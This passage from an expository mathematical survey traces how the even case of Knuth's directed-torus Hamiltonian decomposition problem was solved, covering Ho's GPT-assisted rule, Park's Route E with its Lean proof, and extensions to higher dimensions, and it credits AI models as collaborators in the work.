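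By the clock-and-carry criterion, cycles 0 and 1 are Hamiltonian for every m ≥ 3, and cycle 2 is Hamiltonian when m is odd.

When m is even, cycle 2 breaks into m + 2 loops. If k starts odd, it never reaches 0, so i rises by 2 in each of the m/2 applications that bring k back to its starting value. The total rise is m, which is 0 modulo m, so the loop closes. The vertices with odd k form m such loops. If k starts even, it reaches 0 once in every m/2 applications, so i rises by only m − 2, or −2 modulo m. The vertices with even k therefore form two longer loops.

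For m = 4, the return map of cycle 2 has these loops:

| k | Loops of pairs (i, k) | Length of each in the digraph |
|---|---|---|
| odd | (0,1), (2,3) | 8 |
| odd | (1,1), (3,3) | 8 |
| odd | (2,1), (0,3) | 8 |
| odd | (3,1), (1,3) | 8 |
| even | (0,0), (0,2), (2,0), (2,2) | 16 |
| even | (1,0), (1,2), (3,0), (3,2) | 16 |

The first loop, written out in full, is

(0, 3, 1) → (1, 3, 1) → (2, 3, 1) → (2, 3, 2) → (2, 3, 3) → (3, 3, 3) → (0, 3, 3) → (0, 3, 0) → (0, 3, 1).

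It never changes j. The four loops of 8 vertices and two of 16 cover all 64 vertices. Counting the two Hamiltonian cycles, the rule has eight loops, an even number, as the invariant requires.

### Stappers's second attempt

In the four-hour session of 2 March, Claude Opus 4.6 found only part of a rule for even m. Its final program, which Stappers described to Knuth the next day, constructed part of the rule using layers, much as in the odd case, and searched for the rest.

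According to Stappers, Claude spent the last part of the session mostly on speeding up the search "instead of looking for an actual construction". It ran many programs that used simulated annealing or backtracking. Stappers then suggested CP-SAT, a solver in Google's open-source OR-Tools package, and solutions began to appear within seconds.

CP-SAT takes a list of unknowns and conditions and looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. One of its built-in conditions, AddCircuit, requires the selected arcs to form a single closed tour. This suits Knuth's problem because a decomposition is three such tours that together use every arc once. An annealing program, in contrast, has to find single tours by trial and error.

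The faster search still handled one value of m at a time, so its solutions could help with the general problem only if they revealed a pattern.

### Ho's program and the proof by GPT-5.4 Pro

On 4 March, Ho wrote to Knuth that he had a program, generated by OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, that produced a decomposition for even m ≥ 8. He had tested it for all 97 even values from 8 to 200 and for some random even values between 400 and 2000. The digraph for m = 2000 has eight billion vertices. Knuth does not describe how Ho and the model arrived at the rule.

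Unlike Stappers's searches, this program used an explicit formula for all m in its range. But Ho thought it would be "far more chaotic to prove correctness by hand" than for the odd rule, because the pattern was much more complex.

He gave the task to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released. In his prompt, he asked it to "prove rigorously" that the algorithm always yields three cycles of length m³ when m is even and at least 8. He also asked why the algorithm works and whether simpler constructions exist, and he linked to Knuth's note. So the model started with a tested rule and an account of how Claude's layers had helped with odd m.

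The result was a 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* (2026), dated 6 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro as its only named author. Ho told Knuth that the paper was entirely the machine's work and that he had not needed to edit it. Knuth called it "apparently flawless" and announced that the even case was "no longer in doubt". The paper explains why Ho's rule works but offers no simpler one, though others found simpler rules within days.

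### How the rule works

Let h = m/2. The rule has three parts:

- In layers 0 to m−3, use 012.
- In layer m−2, use a table that depends on i and j.
- In layer m−1, use 210 if i is h−1 or h, and otherwise use 120.

The previous section showed that a rule using 012 in all layers but one cannot work, so a working rule needs at least two exceptional layers.

The table for layer m−2 has 39 lines and uses all six permutations. The rule is simple for most values of i. For example, for i from 2 to h−3, the permutation is 012 except that it is 102 at j = m−1−i and 210 at j = m−1. The complicated entries are at i = h−2, h−1, h and h+1, where 021 is common and some of the exceptions depend on whether m is divisible by 4.

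The rule starts at m = 8 because it has separate special instructions for i = 1 and i = h−2. When m = 6, h−2 is 1, so both sets of instructions would apply to the same vertices.

The rule also avoids the sign obstruction in layer m−2. In layer m−1, cycle 2 always bumps i, and the other two cycles exchange their bumps on two lines, which Kempe swaps can do. Since the complete rule has product −1, the arrangement in layer m−2 must be one that Kempe swaps cannot reach from 012.

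The proof uses return maps on layer 0 and starts with cycle 1. Apart from the exceptions, this cycle bumps j in every layer except the last, where it bumps k. Each return to layer 0 then raises k by 1 and leaves i unchanged. If this happened everywhere, the return map would have m separate loops, one for each value of i. The exceptions in the last two layers connect these loops, so the cycle visits all m vertices of layer 0 with one value of i before moving to the next value.

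For m = 8, working through the table gives this order in layer 0:

| i | Values of k, in the order visited |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each row contains all eight values, and the last row leads back to the first. Cycle 1 therefore visits all 64 vertices of layer 0 and has length 512. For larger m, only the four rows around the middle differ from the plain order.

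Cycles 0 and 2 follow a more complicated route, so the proof uses a second return map, this time to one row of layer 0. An excursion is the path from one visit to that row until the next. If the excursions cover the whole layer without overlapping, and the cycle visits the vertices of the chosen row in a single loop, then the return map on layer 0 is a single cycle.

For cycle 2, a row consists of the vertices of layer 0 with the same j, and the chosen row is j = 0. From most vertices in this row, the cycle goes straight to the next vertex in the row. Only the three vertices with i = h−2, h−1 and h start long excursions. These excursions pass through all the other rows, and each vertex in those rows lies on exactly one of them.

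The order in which the three excursions return determines the number of loops. Of the six ways to match the three starting points with the three points of return, only two give a single loop, while three give two loops and one gives three. The proof therefore tracks the order of the excursions from row to row. Each ordinary row rotates the order by one place. The middle rows exchange two of the excursions, so the later rotations cancel the earlier ones. If they did not cancel, the result could depend on h modulo 3, and the rule might fail for some m.

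When m = 8, cycle 2 meets the row j = 0 at i = 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 and 7, in that order. Swapping 3 and 4 does not break the cycle, because all eight values still belong to one loop. When h is odd, the values come in numerical order.

Cycle 0 works similarly, with rows of constant k and three long excursions from the row k = 0. When h is even, the values of j come in their natural order. When m = 10, the order is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 5, 9, which is again a single loop.

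The paper often shows one substitution into the 39-line table in full and gives only the results for the other cases, so a reader who wants to check the whole proof has to redo many routine calculations.

### The values 4 and 6, and some mistaken web pages

The proof covers every even m ≥ 8. Stappers had already found decompositions for m = 4 and m = 6 by computer, and these complete the even case. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* now gives a single three-dimensional construction that covers every even m ≥ 4.

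Engineer's Codex still describes m = 4 and 6 as "unresolved by any general construction". The lack of a general construction was never a gap in the solution, because neither value needed one, and the description is now out of date. The page also misnames the model behind Ho's program as GPT-5.4-codex.

Like Google DeepMind's outdated listing, Knuth's note can give the impression that the even case is open. Knuth left the statement that the problem "remains open for even values of m" in the main text when he added the news of the solution at the end.

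A page called *Claude's Cycles — Even m Playground* claims that no decomposition exists for any even m. It argues that bumping the same coordinate twice returns to the starting vertex, "since 2 divides m". That is true only for m = 2. For m = 4, two bumps of i lead from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), and it takes four to return. The page also shows that Claude's rule for odd m fails when m = 4, but this does not rule out decompositions built by other rules.

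## Simpler rules for even m and proofs that cover every m

Ho's rule and its proof settled the problem for even m from 8 up, but the rule contains a 39-line table. In the 6 March revision, where he announced the proof, Knuth also described a simpler rule for even m that Keston Aquino-Michaels had just sent him.

### Aquino-Michaels's two agents

Aquino-Michaels worked with two AI agents, a GPT model and Claude, that shared their data, whereas Exocija had pasted text between two such models by hand. This work produced a new rule for odd m and a rule for even m that Knuth called "elegant" and "considerably simpler" than Ho's. Aquino-Michaels published both rules in a 20-page paper, *Completing Claude's Cycles* (2026), with an analysis of the collaboration. Knuth thought GPT and Claude had complementary skills and that the analysis might matter for how people tackle other new problems.

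The even rule came with a computer check but no general proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check went up to m = 2000.

### Park's Route E

In the same month, Sanghyun Park of Yonsei University in South Korea proved that a decomposition exists for every m ≥ 3. For odd m, Park used the five Kempe swaps described in the previous section. For even m ≥ 6, Park used a rule called Route E, which changes only the three lowest layers:

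- In layers 3 to m−1, use 012.
- In layer 2, use 210 if j = 0, and otherwise 012.
- In layer 1, use 102 if i = 0, and otherwise 201.
- In layer 0, use 120 except at the vertices in the table below.

The exceptions in layer 0 depend on the remainder when m is divided by 6. If it is 0 or 2, they are as follows, with each vertex given by its coordinates i and j:

| Permutation | Main line | Extra vertices |
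|---|---|---|
| 102 | (i, 1) for i from 1 to m−3 | (0, 0), (m−1, 2) |
| 021 | (i, m−i) for i from 1 to m−3 | (0, 1), (m−1, 0) |
| 210 | (0, j) for j from 2 to m−1 | (1, 0) |
| 012 | none | (m−2, 1) |
| 201 | none | (m−2, 2) |

The three main lines are parts of the lines j = 1, k = 0 and i = 0. Altogether, 3m − 1 of the m² vertices in layer 0 are exceptions. For m = 102, that is 305 out of 10,404, or about 3%.

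For m = 6, the smallest case, the exceptions take up almost half of the layer:

| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 102 | 021 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| i = 1 | 210 | 102 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 021 |
| i = 2 | 120 | 102 | 120 | 120 | 021 | 120 |
| i = 3 | 120 | 102 | 120 | 021 | 120 | 120 |
| i = 4 | 120 | 012 | 201 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| i = 5 | 021 | 120 | 102 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

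In layers 1 and 2, two cycles only exchange their bumps on a line, which Kempe swaps can also do. The arrangement in layer 0 must therefore be what avoids the sign obstruction.

### Shifts with a few exceptions

Away from the exceptions, all three return maps are simple. Cycle 2, for instance, bumps i in layer 0, j in layer 1 and k in all the remaining layers. One return to layer 0 therefore raises i and j by 1 and raises k by m−2, which is the same as lowering it by 2. The other cycles follow the same pattern:

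| Cycle | Change in i | Change in j | Change in k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

If these shifts applied everywhere, each return map would bring every vertex back to itself after m applications, forming m separate loops. The exceptions have to join these loops into one.

For cycle 2, the exceptions lie on four lines. Each line changes one of the bumps:

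| Vertex of layer 0 | What cycle 2 does differently | Change in (i, j) |
|---|---|---|
| j = 1 | bumps k instead of i in layer 0 | (0, +1) |
| k = 0 | bumps j instead of i in layer 0 | (0, +2) |
| i = m−1 | bumps k instead of j in layer 1 | (+1, 0) |
| j = m−1 | bumps i instead of k in layer 2 | (+2, +1) |

The last two lines come from the tests in layers 1 and 2. A cycle that starts with i = m−1 and bumps i enters layer 1 with i = 0, where the rule gives it a different bump. The test in layer 2 works the same way for j. A few vertices at or near the points where the lines meet have special rules.

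### A second return map

Cycle 2 usually raises j by 1 on each return to layer 0, so it comes back to the row j = 0 about once every m returns. Park therefore defined a second return map, which takes each visit to this row to the next. A vertex in the row has only one free coordinate, i, so the second map permutes m numbers. The proof of Ho's rule used the same method, but there only three vertices of the row started long excursions. In Route E, nearly every vertex starts one, and most of these excursions have the same length.

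For most starting values of i, the excursion meets each of the four exceptional lines once. It also contains m−4 ordinary returns. Together these m returns raise j by

(m−4) + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = m,

which brings the cycle back to the row. They raise i by

(m−4) + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = m−1,

which is the same as lowering it by 1. The cycle can meet the lines in different orders, depending on whether i is odd or even, but the totals stay the same. When i = 4, a special vertex takes the place of two of the exceptions and again gives the same totals.

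Park works through cycle 2 for m = 6 as an example. Here are all six excursions, with the vertices of layer 0 written as (i, j):

| Start | Vertices of layer 0 before the next visit to the row | Returns | Next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | (0,0) | 1 | i = 1 |
| i = 1 | (1,0), (2,1), (2,2), (3,3), (3,5) | 5 | i = 5 |
| i = 5 | (5,0), (5,2), (5,3), (0,3), (1,4), (2,5) | 6 | i = 4 |
| i = 4 | (4,0), (5,1), (0,1), (0,2), (1,3), (2,4) | 6 | i = 3 |
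| i = 3 | (3,0), (4,1), (4,2), (4,4), (5,5), (0,5) | 6 | i = 2 |
| i = 2 | (2,0), (3,1), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4), (0,4), (1,5), (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5) | 12 | i = 0 |

The excursion from i = 3 shows the usual pattern. Two of its six returns are ordinary and start at (3,0) and (4,4). The other four start at (4,1), where j = 1; (4,2), where k = 0; (5,5), where i = 5; and (0,5), where j = 5.

The last column shows that the six starting points form a single loop in the order 0, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The excursions take 1 + 5 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 12 = 36 returns, which is the number of vertices in layer 0.

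These two facts prove that the return map is a single cycle. Starting from any vertex in the row, the map returns to that vertex only after all the excursions, and by the argument in the first section it cannot repeat any other vertex on the way. It therefore visits 36 different vertices, which is the whole layer.

The same argument works for every even m ≥ 6. Cycle 2 meets the row at i = 0, 1, m−1, m−2, and so on down to 2, and then returns to 0. The excursions from 0, 1 and 2 take 1, m−1 and 2m returns, and the other m−3 take m each. The total is

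1 + (m−1) + 2m + (m−3)m = m².

The argument also makes it unnecessary to check separately that no two arcs of a cycle lead to the same vertex. Suppose two arcs did, and take the lowest layer where this happens to outgoing arcs. No arcs collide below that layer, so the cycle reaches each of its vertices from a different vertex of layer 0. Two vertices of layer 0 would then return to the same vertex, which is impossible if the return map is a single cycle.

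Cycles 0 and 1 need the same kind of calculation, with the row k = 0 in place of j = 0. For m = 6, the results are:

| Cycle | Row | Values of i, in the order visited | Returns in each excursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | k = 0 | 0, 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 | 1, 11, 5, 9, 5, 5 |
| 1 | k = 0 | 0, 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 1, 8, 9, 9, 8, 1 |
| 2 | j = 0 | 0, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1, 5, 6, 6, 6, 12 |

Each list of returns adds up to 36, so all three cycles are Hamiltonian, with 216 vertices each.

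### Why the remainder modulo 6 matters

In cycle 1, an ordinary return raises both i and k by 1, so i − k doesn't change. On the line i = 0, the cycle bumps j instead of k in layer 0, which raises i − k by 1 and leaves k unchanged. On the line j = 1, it bumps i instead of k, which raises i − k by 2. A typical excursion meets each line once, so the cycle returns to the row k = 0 with i raised by 3. This takes m + 2 returns: m ordinary ones to bring k back to 0, and the two exceptional ones.

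Steps of 3 sort the values of i into three chains. One runs 0, 2, 5, 8 and so on, another 1, 4, 7, and the last 3, 6, 9. Near the top of the range, the exceptions send m−3 to 1, m−2 to 0 and m−1 to 3. Which chain ends at which of these values depends on m:

| Remainder of m modulo 6 | Chain from 0 leads to | Chain from 1 leads to | Chain from 3 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
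| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The chains join into one loop for remainders 0 and 2, but for remainder 4 each chain leads back to its own start. With m = 10, for example, the loops on the row are (0, 2, 5, 8), (1, 4, 7) and (3, 6, 9). Their excursion lengths total 26, 37 and 37, so cycle 1 splits into loops of 260, 370 and 370 vertices in the digraph. The other two cycles are still Hamiltonian, which makes five loops in all. Since five is odd, the sign obstruction is not the reason the rule fails.

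Park repaired the rule for remainder 4 by changing layer 0 as follows:

- On the line i = 1, use 210, except for 012 at (1, 1) and 201 at (1, m−1).
- At (2, 0) and (2, m−1), use 210.
- Leave all the other vertices as they were.

The number of exceptions in layer 0 rises to 4m − 2. The changes don't affect cycle 2, because each new permutation has the same last digit as the one it replaces.

The new line gives cycle 1 an extra exception each time i reaches 1. A typical excursion now raises i by 2 from an even value and by 6 from an odd value. For m = 10, cycle 1 meets the row in the order 0, 2, 5, 1, 3, 9, 7, 4, 6, 8 and then returns to 0. The excursions take 1, 13, 14, 1, 14, 16, 16, 12, 12 and 1 returns, which add up to the required 100.

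The repair also alters cycle 0, whose typical excursion raises i by 4 instead of 2. Park had to list the resulting chains separately for remainders 4 and 10 modulo 12, but in both cases the chains join into a single loop.

The repair fails without the extra line. If one restores 120 at the vertices that the repair set to 210 and keeps the other changes, the excursions of cycle 1 from i = 1 and i = m−1 both end at i = 3, so the cycle cannot be Hamiltonian.

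### The table for m = 4

Route E starts at m = 6, so Park gave a separate solution for m = 4 in the form of a table. It can be arranged by layers. Each cell lists the permutations for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order:

| Layer | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210, 210, 201, 201 | 210, 201, 201, 210 | 201, 201, 210, 210 | 201, 210, 210, 201 |
| 1 | 012, 201, 210, 210 | 120, 012, 210, 201 | 021, 120, 120, 102 | 012, 210, 201, 210 |
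| 2 | 120, 021, 120, 102 | 210, 102, 120, 012 | 021, 210, 210, 102 | 120, 120, 021, 201 |
| 3 | 021, 120, 012, 201 | 120, 021, 021, 201 | 210, 012, 102, 012 | 021, 021, 201, 120 |

Layer 0 has a simple pattern, with 210 where k is 0 or 3 and 201 where k is 1 or 2. The other layers look irregular.

The digraph has only 64 vertices, so the table can be checked by hand. Cycle 0 visits layer 0 at the following pairs (i, j), in order: (0,0), (1,1), (3,1), (3,2), (1,2), (1,3), (3,3), (3,0), (0,2), (0,3), (1,0), (2,2), (2,0), (0,1), (2,1), (2,3). It then returns to (0,0). These are all 16 vertices of the layer, so the cycle is Hamiltonian. The same check shows that the other two cycles are Hamiltonian.

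Stappers had already settled this case by computer, but the table makes Park's proof self-contained.

### The Lean proof and the role of AI

Park also maintains a Lean version of the proof, which covers the odd rule and Route E and uses Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Kim Morrison's Lean proof from early March was for Claude's rule, which works only for odd m, so Park's version extends computer-checked proof to even m.

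This check is particularly useful for Route E because the written proof requires the exact excursion from every starting value in three cycles, with different formulas for different remainders of m. One overlooked exception would make the count wrong. Park also supplied programs that build the rule for given even values of m and compare the results with the formulas in the proof. Another program follows the three cycles for m = 4. Park describes these programs as independent checks that are not part of the written proof for m ≥ 6.

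Park used large language models to help with writing and coding, and personally verified all the mathematics. Unlike Ho, Park does not credit a model with finding the rule.

### Long proofs for short rules

Park's theorem showed that a different rule works for every even m, so Aquino-Michaels's even rule remained unproved. Lin and colleagues at Google Research set out to prove it as a test of Stellar Colosseum, a system that coordinates many AI agents on long mathematical proofs.

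The rule is short, but it has different cases and several exceptions at the boundaries. A proof must show how these interact for every even m. Route E shows how much work this can take, even when most of the digraph uses a single permutation.

In Colosseum, some agents propose proof strategies while others look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The system then checks whether a strategy is definite enough to develop. An important lemma may still be unproved, but its statement and its place in the argument must be clear. Next, the system divides the proof into sections and records which ones depend on which, so that agents can write independent sections at the same time.

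A reviewer checks each section, and any section that fails is rewritten without changing the others. When all the sections are complete, several reviewers read the whole proof. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject it, even if most reviewers would accept it. After a rejection, the system repairs the faulty sections or, if the strategy has failed, goes back to searching for a new one.

At difficult points, the system writes many candidate texts. By default, it starts with 16, each with a critic's report. Agents combine random groups of five to produce eight new versions, then combine those to produce five, and finally one. The groups can overlap, so a good idea has several chances to be kept. The search for a strategy can start with more than 100 candidates.

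The system produced a 46-page proof draft for Aquino-Michaels's rule and a 75-page draft for a second simple rule, which Michael Brenner, Honghao Lin, Vahab Mirrokni and David Woodruff introduced in a separate note.

Lin and colleagues don't report the cost of the two drafts, but the settings suggest that it was considerable. In the standard setting, one pass through a difficult stage produces 30 texts, each with at least one critic, or about 60 model calls. A long proof has many sections, some of which need several attempts.

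The checks on the drafts also differed in kind from Park's. Colosseum's reviewers are language models that read ordinary mathematical prose, and as Lin and colleagues point out, failing to find an error does not establish that a proof is correct. In a separate test on 300 research-level theorems, an automated grader accepted 54% of the proofs the system produced when running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system had to submit a proof for every theorem, so this figure does not measure how often its reviewers approve a faulty one, but it is a good reason to want an outside check on a 75-page argument. A Lean version of either draft would provide that check.

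### The even solutions compared

*Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* gives Park's later construction for all even m ≥ 4, which replaces both Route E and the m = 4 table. The construction agrees with a prescribed pattern at four vertices so that it can be used as a step towards higher dimensions.

The earlier solutions differ as follows:

| Rule | Length | Even values covered | Proof | Checks |
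|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's | Two exceptional layers, one with a 39-line table | 8 and up | 14 pages, by GPT-5.4 Pro | Program runs for all values from 8 to 200 and some up to 2000 |
| Aquino-Michaels's | Much shorter than Ho's | Tested up to 2000 | 46-page draft, by Colosseum | Program runs and AI reviewers |
| Second simple rule | A compact set of instructions | All, according to the draft proof | 75-page draft, by Colosseum | AI reviewers |
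| Route E | Three exceptional layers, with up to six permutations in layer 0 | 6 and up | Written proof by Park | Lean and test programs |
| Table for m = 4 | 64 entries | 4 only | Following three cycles of 64 steps | Test program |

A simpler rule does not always have a shorter proof. The proof of Ho's complicated rule is less than a third as long as the draft for Aquino-Michaels's simpler one, partly because GPT-5.4 Pro left many routine calculations to the reader. Route E gives the strongest assurance that decompositions exist for all even m, because Lean has checked the general argument and the one remaining case fits in a small table.

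## More dimensions and other exercises from the same chapter

Knuth's problem makes sense for any number d of coordinates. The vertices are the m^d lists of d numbers modulo m, and d arcs leave each vertex, one for each coordinate. The task is to divide the arcs into d directed Hamiltonian cycles. With d = 4 and m = 3, for example, the digraph has 324 arcs to divide into four cycles, each visiting all 81 vertices.

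Layers and return maps work as before, except that each layer now has m^(d−1) vertices.

By September 2026, Park had completed the answer for every d ≥ 2 and every m ≥ 3. A decomposition always exists. The cases fell in this order:

| Number of coordinates | Odd m | Even m from 4 up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Older theorems | Older theorems |
| 3 | February and March 2026 | March 2026 |
| 4, 6, 8, 9 and others with no prime factor above 3 | Follows from 2 and 3 | Follows from 2 and 3 |
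| 5 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| 7 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| All others | May 2026 | September 2026 |

### How small dimensions combine

The four-dimensional case follows from the two-dimensional one. The four coordinates form two pairs, and each pair gives an m × m grid whose arcs split into two cycles, H and H′, of length m². The two copies of H together form an m² × m² grid, which again splits into two Hamiltonian cycles. The two copies of H′ give two more in the same way.

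Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates*, states that if the digraph with a coordinates and side length m can be split into Hamiltonian cycles, and so can the one with b coordinates and side length m^a, then so can the one with ab coordinates and side length m. Since two and three coordinates work for every m ≥ 3, so does any number of coordinates whose only prime factors are 2 and 3. The first number this leaves out is five, which needed its own construction because the rule cannot produce a prime number of coordinates from smaller ones.

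### Five coordinates and odd m

Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*, proved that for every odd m ≥ 3, the arcs of the five-dimensional digraph split into five directed Hamiltonian cycles. We number both the coordinates and the cycles from 0 to 4, and add these numbers modulo 5. For m ≥ 5 the direction rule is:

- In layer 1, the bump depends on which coordinates are 0.
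- In layer 2, cycle c bumps coordinate c + 3.
- In layer 3, cycle c bumps coordinate c + 4.
- In all other layers, cycle c bumps coordinate c.

In layer 1, Park first lowers the last coordinate by 1, so that the five numbers add up to 0 modulo m. Four of them cannot be 0 unless the fifth is too, which leaves 27 possible sets of zeros. This table gives the instructions for cycle 0:

| Cycle 0 bumps coordinate | When the coordinates equal to 0 are exactly |
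|---|---|
| 0 | none; 0; 1; 2; 0 and 1; 0 and 2; all five |
| 1 | 4; 0 and 4; 1 and 4; 2 and 3; 0, 1 and 4; 0, 3 and 4; 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 0 and 3; 0, 1 and 3; 0, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 4; 0, 2 and 4; 2, 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 3; 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 3 and 4; 0, 1 and 2; 1, 2 and 4; 1, 3 and 4 |

Adding c to every coordinate number in the table gives the rule for cycle c. For instance, if only coordinate 0 is 0, cycles 1 and 2 swap their usual bumps and the other three cycles keep theirs.

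The five cycles are therefore rotated copies of one another. Claude had tried rotated copies in three dimensions and concluded in exploration 29 that they could not work. That conclusion was too broad for even m, because *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* contains a three-dimensional rule that uses rotated copies for every even m ≥ 4.

Ruling out collisions means showing that exactly one of the five arcs into each vertex belongs to cycle 0. This depends only on whether each coordinate of the vertex, adjusted as above, is 0, 1, −1 or something else, so comparing the 27 cases covers every odd m.

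### Following the five-dimensional return map

Because of the rotation, Park needed to study only cycle 0. Between consecutive visits to layer 1, the cycle bumps coordinate 0 a total of m−3 times, coordinates 3 and 4 once each, and the coordinate given by the table once. The return map therefore adds (−3, 0, 0, 1, 1) to the five coordinates and then 1 more to the coordinate given by the table.

No coordinate of this map advances by a fixed step, so the clock-and-carry criterion does not apply directly. Park looked only at the visits where the table gives coordinate 2. These are the vertices (0, a, b, 0, −a−b) with a + b ≠ 0, and there are m(m−1) of them. Let h = (m−1)/2. From one such visit to the next, b always rises by 1, and a changes as follows:

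- If b is not m−1, a rises by h, except that it stays the same when a + b = h.
- If b is m−1, a stays the same, except that 0 becomes 1.

After m of these excursions, b is back at its starting value. If it started at 0, a has risen by 1, skipping the value 0. For m = 5 the whole route is:

| Pairs (a, b), in order | Applications of the return map |
|---|---|
| (1,0), (3,1), (0,2), (0,3), (2,4) | 15 + 40 + 30 + 40 + 4 = 129 |
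| (2,0), (2,1), (4,2), (1,3), (3,4) | 30 + 40 + 15 + 40 + 4 = 129 |
| (3,0), (0,1), (2,2), (4,3), (4,4) | 40 + 15 + 40 + 30 + 4 = 129 |
| (4,0), (1,1), (1,2), (3,3), (0,4) | 40 + 30 + 40 + 15 + 113 = 238 |

The last pair leads back to (1,0). The 20 excursions take 625 applications in total, which is the number of vertices in a layer. The return map is therefore a single cycle, by the same argument as for Route E, and each of the five cycles has length 3,125.

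The proof uses the fact that m is odd when it sets the value of h. Usually a + b rises by h + 1 on each excursion, and h + 1 is coprime to m because 2(h + 1) ≡ 1 (mod m). For m = 3 there are too few layers for the general rule, so Park reordered the constant layers and printed the resulting 81-vertex cycle in full.

Park checked the complete theorem in Lean, including the finite tables. Park credits OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with helping to explore the proof, including the design of the layer 1 table and the case analysis of the return map. GPT-5.5 Codex helped draft the Lean version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 helped with exposition and polish. The models contributed more here than to the three-dimensional paper, but Park again verified all the mathematics.

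### From seven coordinates to any number

The seven-dimensional proof of May 2026 also covers every odd m. For m ≥ 7, each layer assigns seven kinds of instruction, one to each cycle, and Park showed that it is enough to control how often each cycle receives each kind, regardless of order. For one of these kinds, the number of times each cycle receives it must be coprime to m, so every cycle needs it at least once. Only one cycle receives it in each layer, so there must be at least seven layers. Park therefore settled m = 3 and m = 5 with explicit solutions checked in Lean.

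Later that month, Park solved the problem in every dimension for odd m. Park combined the solutions for dimensions 2, 3, 5 and 7 with the rule for products and a construction that turns a solution in b dimensions into one in 2b + 1. For example, the solution in 5 dimensions gives one in 11.

A much shorter proof followed in June. Park (2026), in *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem*, starts with a ring of m points and d parallel arcs from each point to the next. Each of d cycles takes one arc at every point. Park then replaces the position x on the ring with two coordinates u and v, where u + v = x. Each step that increased x by 1 now increases either u or v by 1. By the clock-and-carry criterion, with x as the clock, the new cycle visits all m² vertices exactly when the number of times it increases v in one round is coprime to m.

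With d = 3 and m = 3, let cycle 0 choose v at x = 0, cycle 1 at x = 1 and cycle 2 at x = 2. Each cycle chooses v once per round, so each visits all nine vertices. At every vertex, two cycles bump u and one bumps v. Splitting u in the same way gives a decomposition in three dimensions, and in general d − 1 splits are enough. The hard part is making every count coprime to m at every split. Park proved that this is always possible for odd m.

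GPT-5.5 Pro suggested the splitting idea and an overly general claim about balancing the choices. A counterexample with m = 3 led to the corrected theorem.

When m is even, the method already fails at the first split with d = 3. At each of the m points, one of the three cycles chooses v, so the three counts add up to m. Each count would have to be odd, but three odd numbers can't add up to an even number. The same conflict limited Claude's serpentine layers to odd m. It disappears when the number of cycles is even, and *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* uses splitting for every even d.

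For even m and odd d ≥ 7, Park starts with d cycles that together form d + 1 loops, an even number. The splits preserve all the loops. At the end, rearranging three of the cycles removes the extra loop. Exchanges between two cycles at a time could not remove it because of the sign obstruction. Separate constructions cover d = 3 and d = 5.

The theorem excludes m = 2, for which no decomposition exists when d = 3. A decomposition does exist for m = 2 and every even d. This follows from the product rule, because decompositions exist for two coordinates with side length 2 and for any number of coordinates with side length 4.

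Park reports that generative AI "contributed extensively" to the proofs, calculations, Lean code and exposition. The work on even m used GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while Park chose the research direction and proof strategy. The Lean version of the full theorem relies on the three standard axioms and on 106 finite checks that Lean ran as compiled code, so a reader has to trust the compiler as well as Lean's kernel.

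### Sides of different lengths

When the sides differ, Keating's condition settles products of two directed cycles, but there is no general criterion for three or more. The theorem on equal sides does give some examples, because it implies that if several digraphs have the same number of vertices (at least three) and each splits into r directed Hamiltonian cycles, then their product also splits into directed Hamiltonian cycles. For instance, the 3 × 9 grid meets Keating's condition, so it splits into two cycles of length 27, and the product of two such grids, with sides 3, 9, 3 and 9, splits into four Hamiltonian cycles.

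The theorem on two Hamiltonian paths that share no arcs, which Park completed in May 2026, holds for all side lengths. But in three or more dimensions, two paths leave many arcs unused, so the theorem does not provide the missing criterion.

### Exercise 224

Knuth's draft chapter has other research problems on Hamiltonian cycles. Exercise 7.2.2.4–224, which Knuth rated 46 out of 50, is to prove or disprove that a digraph called SB(3, n) has no Hamiltonian cycle when n is even. Li (2026) proved that it has none in *SB(3,n) has no Hamiltonian cycle when n is even*.

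The vertices of SB(m, n) are the strings of n digits from 0 to m−1. Each vertex has two outgoing arcs. Both move the first digit to the end, but one leaves it unchanged (a "save") and the other raises it by 1 modulo m (a "bump"). In SB(3, 3), for example, 012 leads to 120 and 121. That digraph has a Hamiltonian cycle, which starts 000, 001, 010, 100, 002.

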